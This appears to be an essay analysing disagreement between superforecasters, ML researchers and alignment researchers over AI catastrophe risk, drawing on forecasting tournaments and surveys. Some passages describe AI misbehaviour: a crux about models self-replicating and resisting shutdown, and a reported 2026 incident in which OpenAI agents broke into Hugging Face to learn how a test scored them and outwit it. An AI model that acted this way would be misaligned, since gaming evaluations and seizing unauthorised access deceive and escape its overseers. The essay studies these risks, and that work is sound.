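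A second critic named several camps outside this circle, including people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these camps had been decently represented. The criticism shows that the 25% median describes one community, but adding people from the missing camps would not necessarily lower it. People close to the institute and pause campaigners are generally more pessimistic than the average safety researcher, while academics are generally less pessimistic.

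### Disagreement within each group

FRI has published the XPT participants' individual answers. Among superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the highest estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts were closer together. Two gave extremely low figures, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 varied far more, by a factor of roughly ten billion.

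Some of the disagreement matters less than these factors suggest. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion disagree by a factor of a million, but both would probably ignore the risk. The disagreement between 0.1% and 50% has much larger consequences, and estimates from the XPT's AI experts covered that entire range.

When answers are this spread out, the choice of summary statistic can matter as much as the choice of group. For example, five forecasters might put the probability of a disaster at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 1%, 5% and 44%.

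| Statistic | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 10% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five answers and take the fifth root | 0.12% |

The mean is ten times the median, and the median is about eight times the geometric mean. The forecaster who said 44% accounts for nearly all of the mean. The two who gave tiny numbers have the most influence on the geometric mean. If the lowest answer were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 0.03%, and if it were zero, the geometric mean would be zero. The mean and median would barely change in either case.

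Comparing one group's mean with another's median can make the groups look further apart than they are. In the 2023 ESPAI, for example, the mean was more than three times the median. The median can also jump sharply, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. When nearly half of a group says 10% or more and many of the others say 5%, a few people changing their minds can double the median. This may partly explain why the median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

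### Paying forecasters to predict one another

FRI used reciprocal scoring for the XPT's long-run questions. The idea is that if forecasters expect each other to think carefully and report honestly, each forecaster's best guess at the others' answer is their own careful estimate of the truth.

This fails for a forecaster who believes the others are wrong. Suppose a superforecaster privately thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% but expects the group's median to be 2%. They would earn the most by predicting a median of 2%, however good the arguments for 20% are. They could still have reported 20% as their own forecast, but they would have earned nothing extra for it, and after months of guessing what others would say, they might have drifted towards 2% anyway.

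Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to look for a number that everyone else will have seen. FRI's background material on AI extinction included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others were reluctant to go above 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate, which they took to be the pessimists' position. If so, the scoring method may have lowered the highest estimates, and the list of earlier estimates may have raised the lowest.

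These factors seem less likely to explain the gap between the groups, since both had the same incentives and the same list. The spread within each group also suggests that many participants resisted the pull towards an expected median. The experts may have relied more heavily than the superforecasters on the published estimates, many of which came from people in the experts' own circles. This is only a guess, because the XPT had no comparison group without the list.

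The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates than the rest. The top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, about a quarter of the median for all the superforecasters. This is evidence for lower estimates if you trust reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters by how well they predict others' answers, but it may equally mean that people with ordinary views find it easier to guess what others think.

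### How the wording changes the answer

The largest wording effect in the XPT was among members of the public. FRI asked some of them for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%. It gave others examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

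People who rarely deal with small probabilities may have no settled number in mind, and may pick one that seems small on whatever scale they see, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Critics of ESPAI have therefore asked whether a researcher who answers 5% means something closer to one in a million.

AI Impacts thinks it's unlikely that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller number. A researcher who wanted to give a minuscule probability in whole percentages would naturally write 0 or 1. Many other respondents answered 10% or 50%, which they can't plausibly have meant as tiny numbers, and it would be odd if only the people at 5% were confused. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't, although they had presumably had more time to notice such a mistake. These are good arguments about people who work with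 numbers daily, but they don't establish that a "1 in X" version of ESPAI would produce the same median, and nobody seems to have tried one.

Other ESPAI results suggest that technical training doesn't stop wording from affecting people's answers. In the 2024 survey, as Portfolio reports, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to believe that the two are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the answers differ so much. Wording mattered less for the questions about extinction and disempowerment, since all the versions in 2023 had medians of 5% or 10%.

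Wording can also mislead readers of the results. In LEAP's first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, FRI changed its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

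The correction doesn't affect LEAP's estimates of AI catastrophe, which come from a different question in a later wave. It does weaken the common claim that the experts put a 23% probability on the very fast progress that heads of AI companies predict, because nobody can work out that probability from the answers.

### The part of the gap that remains

The experts and superforecasters in each FRI study answered the same questions, so wording and incentives can explain the gap between them only if the two groups reacted differently to them. This is quite likely for the shortest deadlines, where superforecasters used to fine distinctions may write a much smaller number than experts who share their vague sense that a catastrophe is "almost impossible". This explanation is less convincing for catastrophe by 2100, where both groups were using familiar percentages.

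Recruitment probably explains more of the gap for 2100. If it accounts for the whole fall in the experts' median between the XPT and LEAP, the XPT experts' median was two to three times what a broader set of experts would have given.

The gap between safety leaders and machine-learning researchers is easier to attribute to recruitment, because the safety leaders were an invited group. Selection could account for the whole gap, and a wider sample of alignment researchers might give an estimate above or below the 25%.

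A twofold difference between LEAP's experts and superforecasters remains. It could shrink further if the experts who joined are still more worried than those who declined. The superforecasters' estimates are harder to attribute to recruitment, because nearly all the superforecasters FRI invited took part, and their median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was close to 2% in both 2022 and 2026.

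## Why did months of argument not bring the groups together?

If superforecasters had given low estimates of AI risk only because they hadn't heard something that AI specialists knew, they would have learned it during a few months of discussion. The two groups' estimates would then have converged, and a modest reasoner could have adopted the shared figure without choosing between the groups. In Lewis's example, two people who each have a coin reach agreement this way as soon as they hear each other's reports.

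Robert Aumann proved a theorem that supports this expectation. Suppose rational people start with identical priors, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. If their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be the same. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the result and warns that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. People who keep disagreeing after a long discussion must fail to meet at least one of Aumann's conditions. They may have started with different priors, reasoned badly, or failed to convince each other that they were reasoning well. Someone deciding whom to defer to would like to know which of these happened.

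### Little movement in the tournament

The XPT's experts and superforecasters argued in mixed teams, and FRI rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about short-run AI developments but disagreed about the risk of extinction.

Several commentators blamed the quality of the debate, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects their complaints. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem of the tournament, recalled that team members posted fewer comments and messages over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in two months while forecasting a dozen other subjects. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.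 He also admitted he had been unprepared to explain to sceptical teammates why he thought people were underrating AI.

McCluskey's complaint may reflect the teammates he happened to have, since FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The other complaints are harder to dismiss. If they are right, the XPT mostly shows that people don't change their minds in a half-hearted debate, and a better debate might have brought the groups together.

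### A second attempt with fewer people

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, whom it expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

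Over eight weeks the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls.

Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would not have counted.

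| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two groups' medians ended about 20 percentage points apart, and the most worried skeptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. FRI had picked participants for their disagreement, so the lack of movement is more informative than the size of the gap, which doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and AI specialists are in general.

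Forecasts changed little, and mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which is hardly more optimistic.

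The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive. When FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

### How FRI scored a crux

In this study, a crux was a question, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change people's beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. FRI and the participants thought of about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. FRI worked out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no:

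P(catastrophe | no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes)] ÷ [1 − P(yes)]

It then calculated two scores for each question. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between the forecasts of two people who disagree.

The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the median pair of participants on this question, whom they call Yael and Blake.

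Yael, from the concerned group, put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a skeptic, put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. Yael gave the crux a 31.5% chance of coming true and would move to 30.5% on catastrophe if it did and 19.4% if it didn't. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and would stay at about 0.2% on catastrophe either way. The gap would therefore grow to about 30.3 points if the crux came true and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't.

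FRI weighted the two outcomes by a compromise probability for the crux, derived from the geometric mean of the pair's odds. Yael's odds are 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.46 and Blake's are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.18. Their geometric mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. FRI's own score uses a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, resolving the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement, which FRI converts to 1.2 points.

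Even this one-point narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability of a yes. If you use only Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect new evidence to push their own forecast in a particular direction.

The skeptics' low estimates also limited how much any one question could be expected to narrow the gap. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, since that alone would put their present estimate above 0.1%. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one, but FRI didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of answers. For another pair, the METR question alone would remove 23% of the disagreement.

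### The leading cruxes, and the evidence by late 2026

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the leading cruxes, and for one about AI forecasting skill on which evidence has since appeared. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always combine exactly.

| Question, for 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Skeptics' risk if yes / no |
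|---|---|---|---|
| Does METR or a similar evaluator find the three abilities? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Does the computing power needed for a top benchmark result fall 100-fold within a month? | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Do two major powers spend at least a year in a declared war? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
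| Do the XPT's superforecasters put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Do top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Does an AI system forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters? | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

A yes on the METR question would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten, but skeptics thought a yes very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate if 2030 arrives without such a finding. Neither group's median member would change their forecast on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the government had made developers test AI systems before deployment, although both subjects are much discussed.

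None of these questions has to be settled before 2030, but there is already some evidence on a few. FRI reported that a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, which brings the forecasting question close to a yes, though a yes requires an AI system to beat a whole team. Judging by the small differences in that row, a yes would change few minds.

There is little sign so far that superforecasters are becoming more worried. In mid-2026, those on LEAP put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%. Since nearly any route to extinction would also be a catastrophe, their median for extinction should be even lower, well below 5%. However, they are a different panel from the XPT's. Alignment researchers don't seem to be becoming less worried either. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 25%, the same as the concerned group's first forecast in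 April 2023, although the safety leaders were also counting disempowerment and causes other than AI.

The most relevant event for the METR question is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Skeptics had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and this was a real demonstration. But it doesn't establish the three abilities, because a model can break into a company without being able to copy itself or resist being shut down. It comes closer to another of the study's questions, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power, but a yes also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. LEAP's latest forecasts came too early to show whether the break-in persuaded any superforecasters.

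### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was, within the next thousand years, to cause human extinction, halve the population, or reduce average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

The two groups expected these outcomes at very different times. The concerned group put a 35% chance on one of them happening before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the rest of the millennium. The skeptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These sum to more than 30% because the medians for separate periods need not sum to the median for the whole millennium.) Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's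 median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

Skeptics expected several obstacles during those four centuries. A long tail of tasks would still need people, robotics would progress slowly, and some AI systems would go unused because they cost too much or governments forbade them.

This agreement is real but not very useful to someone who wants a probability for this century. It depends partly on including outcomes much milder than extinction, and it concerns a period over which nobody has shown forecasting skill. It does suggest that few skeptics considered AI harmless. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

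### Did one side fail to understand the arguments?

The follow-up study makes it less likely that poor understanding caused the gap between the groups. At the end of the study, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said themselves. For example, concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it hard to kill everyone, and skeptics knew that concerned participants thought alignment was a difficult technical problem. If poor understanding did cause the gap, a modest reasoner should defer to whichever group understood the other better, or to people who had been through a proper debate.

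The skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out at least one, the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed this out, noting that the concerned group's own list began with that claim. Listing an argument is also easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems the better word. Still, if ignorance had been keeping the skeptics' estimates down, 80 hours of work should have raised their median by more than 0.02 points.

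### Social and motivational causes

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would change their estimates a lot if alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs at all. Loyalty might explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, the two groups disagreed about whom to defer to, and the modest reasoner faces the same problem.

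One commenter on FRI's summary argued that the concerned group had a stronger motive to hold its position than the skeptics did. If AI safety researchers are right, the commenter reasoned, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to discount the concerned group's confidence somewhat. But the skeptics may also have had motives, such as pride in a method that had worked well for them, and the study didn't measure either group's motives.

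Scholars can be stubborn on other subjects too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

If social causes explain most of the gap, agreement among many members of a group is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may be pressuring one another to conform. Someone deferring to experts should then give less weight to any affected group and hold a wider range of probabilities. Bias in both groups would not show whether the true probability was closer to 0.1% or 20%.

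### Different assumptions about how the world changes

The groups' different starting assumptions are the explanation that best fits the study. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. FRI's participants were all forecasting the same defined event, which left little room for disagreement about definitions or morals. Much of the remaining disagreement was about causes and about what usually happens when something unprecedented seems to be coming.

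Skeptics started from the observation that the world tends to change slowly and that long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Teshi, said that skeptics treat survival as the default and ask what must go wrong, while concerned people treat extinction as the default and ask what must go right.

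Whether survival or extinction is treated as the default can produce most of the gap by itself, even when no single step's probability looks extreme. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50% given the ones before, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 90% given the ones before, its probability is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% probability of extinction.

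Seeing the same evidence doesn't necessarily bring two groups this far apart closer together. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both see something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The skeptic should move to 1% and the concerned person to 77%. Although they interpreted the evidence identically, they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25, and their odds still differ by a factor of 333. The groups' discussion supplied mostly arguments, and much less of the new evidence that might have changed either side's mind.

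Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about what the difference in method shows. One wondered whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record can't support such a prediction. A third accepted this but thought that an argument that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the usual unreliability of theoretical arguments. This last point has some force, but the skeptics' records come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or two, when it is safe to assume slow change.

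If different assumptions explain most of the gap, a group's greater knowledge of AI systems isn't enough reason to defer to it, because the disputed assumptions are largely about technology, institutions and history. A modest reasoner would do better to ask whose assumptions have worked on earlier questions about rapid technological change, and to give both sides some weight if the record is unclear. Most of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, when it will be clear which side understood the preceding seven years better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust that side's views about 2100.

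## Do machine-learning researchers or alignment researchers have the relevant expertise?

No profession studies every part of the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For AI systems to kill more than 10% of humanity on their own initiative, roughly five things have to happen. Developers must build systems with the necessary capabilities. Those systems must end up with goals that conflict with human survival. Companies or governments must deploy them with enough access to computers, money or machinery. The authorities must fail to stop the systems in time. Finally, the resulting harm must be large enough to kill more than 800 million people.

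Machine-learning researchers study capabilities, and alignment researchers study what systems will aim at. Both groups know something about deployment, but the managers who decide on it and the economists who study how firms adopt technology probably know more. Political scientists and historians study how governments respond to new dangers, and superforecasters have had more practice than most AI specialists at predicting what governments will do. The experts on lethality are epidemiologists, weapons experts and people who study how societies survive disasters. If someone deliberately uses AI to kill, the relevant aims are that person's, and alignment researchers have no special knowledge of human motives.

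The parts that neither research group specialises in can change the answer a lot. A reader might give the first three parts probabilities of 90%, 30% and 80%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If the reader then puts political failure at 50% and sufficient lethality at 20%, the product is 2.2%. With both at 75%, it is 12%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore disagree by about as much as superforecasters and AI experts did in the XPT, where their medians were almost exactly 2.2% and 12% respectively.

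### What machine-learning researchers know

People who train AI systems know which abilities are easy to develop and which take years. They can recognise a disaster scenario that depends on a technical confusion, and they know what a proposed safeguard would cost to run. The field is also very large (ESPAI alone contacted almost 20,000 addresses), so a handful of influential people can't easily set its opinion. Reviewers don't judge a paper on image recognition by whether its author expects AI to cause a catastrophe, so the group's median estimate can't be a result of how its members were selected.

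But building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. The engineers who designed the first car engines had no special insight into suburbs or road deaths. AI researchers have not been very consistent even about the future of their own technology. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 conference that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". By December 2024, ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. The questions differ, and nobody can yet prove the 2006 answers wrong, but expectations that changed this much in 18 years are not a firm basis for deference.

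Many machine-learning researchers have also spent little time on the arguments about catastrophe. Field (2025) measured this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he found through the AI safety fellowship that funded his study. Every average he reports for the safety researchers' opinions is a multiple of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from only seven people.

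Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
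| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random field | A statistical model in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours | 41% |
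| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples | 43% |

All the experts had some familiarity with the eighth term, "machine learning algorithms". Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence. According to his results section, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and based on the figures in the table, 37% knew at least a little about it.

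A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation is roughly what people do whenever they train a model, yet 43% of the sample barely knew the term. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though only 37% knew anything about the term for why that might happen. Field's figures show that most researchers haven't read much alignment research, but many may still have thought about the problem.

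### Field's two camps

Field found that opinions clustered into two views. The first is that AI is a controllable tool. People who hold this view tend to say that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second is that advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the first view knew less about AI safety and wanted AGI sooner.

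These are tendencies, and many respondents held views from both camps. Field reports that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

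Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the safety literature rather than opposed to its premises. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion.

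Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. That counts a little against his explanation, though people learn little from a few minutes' reading and only 87 completed that part of the survey. FRI's skeptics are better evidence against it, since their median barely moved after 80 hours of work.

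The forum essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* offers another explanation for why many machine-learning researchers remain unconvinced. It argues that it is harder to make a case for extinction to people who are more conservative about what counts as evidence, and that many researchers are so conservative that they don't seriously consider extinction. If so, a researcher who writes "5%" on a survey may not have a stable estimate. This would weaken the case for deferring to the researchers' median, whether it is high or low.

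### What alignment researchers know

Alignment researchers have studied the question for longer than anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* traces the debate about superhuman AI to online forums in the 1990s, long before there was an industry to worry about. People who have worked on the question for years have usually heard an outsider's first objection many times.

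An AI system can't win a contract, cure a disease or sell shoes while it is switched off, so staying on helps it achieve any of these goals. A capable system might therefore resist being shut down even if nobody built it to value its own survival. Field's survey asked respondents to rate the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.29, and academics gave it 2.93. The safety researchers may be wrong, but they have considered the objection that developers could train systems to accept being switched off. Alignment researchers have spent years studying whether such training would work.

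This expertise mostly covers one of the five parts. Someone who knows a great deal about how training shapes a system's goals may know nothing about how quickly a parliament can pass an emergency law. Alignment researchers also face fewer outside checks than scientists in most fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers, and that many feel they must join a company to do relevant work. Machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned traditional journals too, but their results are usually easier to verify, because another laboratory can run the same program and compare the scores.

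### Are alignment researchers like theologians?

Critics argue that alignment researchers' agreement that the risk is high is weak evidence that it is. If people enter the field because they already think the risk is high, they agreed before they did any research. Similarly, most theologians believe in God, but this is weak evidence that God exists, because people who don't believe rarely become theologians.

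Goldman's way of weighing an expert's opinion shows how much this self-selection matters. Suppose a typical alignment researcher has a 95% chance of calling the risk high if it is high, and an 85% chance if it is low, because most people who thought it was low went into other work. A novice who hears that opinion should multiply their odds that the risk is high by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. If they began at 50%, they should move only to about 53%.

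Sorting by prior belief is also strong enough to produce the whole gap between the two groups, even if alignment researchers have learned nothing that machine-learning researchers don't know. In the December 2024 ESPAI, machine-learning researchers gave a median of 10%, and a quarter of them gave 25% or more. If only those in the upper half had gone into alignment, and none had changed their minds, the median in alignment would be about 25%. That was the AI safety leaders' median in February 2026, although their question also covered causes other than AI.

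But the analogy is imperfect, because people can have good reason to work on preventing a catastrophe they think is unlikely. Even a 2% chance of everyone dying would justify a career. If only the quarter of ESPAI respondents who gave 1% or less had stayed out of alignment research, the median of the rest would be between 10% and 25%, and selection would explain less of the gap.

Some experts were also worried about AI before there was a field that attracted worried people and paid them to work on the risk. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom quote. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

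Several prominent pessimists changed their minds, which is uncommon among people who pick a career to match a belief. The Los Angeles Times notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the concern, at first expected AI to be friendly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were famous for their work in machine learning before they began to warn about it. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing) with them, considers the probability effectively zero, according to Field. There are converts on both sides, and nobody seems to have counted how often researchers move in each direction after studying the question. Such a count would be more informative than more surveys of people already in the field.

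Finally, alignment researchers can test some of their ideas on real systems, which theologians can't do. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that investigators found the agents broke in mainly to learn how a test was scoring them, so that they could outwit it. Instrumental convergence predicts that systems will seek access nobody has granted them if it helps them do better at an assigned task. The incident supports alignment researchers' views on what systems may aim at, but it is much weaker evidence on whether governments would lose control or whether anyone would die.

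### The people who never took up the subject

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that self-selection affects their critics too. Someone who hears the arguments at 20, finds them silly and goes into computer vision will probably never study them again. Thirty years later, that person is a distinguished machine-learning researcher whose low estimate still comes from a first impression. If such a researcher has a 90% chance of calling the risk low when it is low and an 80% chance when it is high, hearing their opinion raises a novice's probability that the risk is low from 50% to 53%. This roughly cancels out the effect of hearing an alignment researcher's opinion.

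This reply explains why the least concerned people in Field's survey also knew the least about alignment. Learning about alignment may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to learn about it, and a single survey can't show which effect is larger. Field's reading passages and FRI's 80 hours had only small effects, which suggests that the pattern is due more to who chooses to study alignment than to what studying it does to their views. This evidence isn't conclusive, because FRI deliberately picked people with very low estimates, who may be unusually hard to persuade.

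Machine-learning researchers are less strongly selected by belief, however, because finding the arguments for AI risk convincing doesn't keep people out of the field the way dismissing them keeps people out of alignment. The ESPAI sample therefore includes both worried and unworried people. For a reader who mainly wants to avoid a group selected by belief, machine-learning researchers are the better choice, even though many of their opinions are shallow.

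An older survey suggests that the groups also differ in how they think. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four sets of experts how likely various long-run outcomes would be if machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Members of a Greek AI association gave existential catastrophe an average of 6%, and highly cited AI authors gave it 8%. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave it 24%, which self-selection might explain. But attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18%, even though they hadn't chosen their field out of fear of powerful AI and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.

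This result fits a distinction that Field quotes from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an engineering approach start from the failures of present systems and expect future problems to resemble them, while those who take a philosophical approach think directly about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any existing system. The philosophers' 18% is weak evidence, since only 43 of them replied and one of the surveyors had organised their conference. Still, it's a reason to think recruiting unworried people into alignment would close only part of the gap.

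### Staff of the leading AI companies

Employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems are another possible group to defer to. Many of them spoke publicly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

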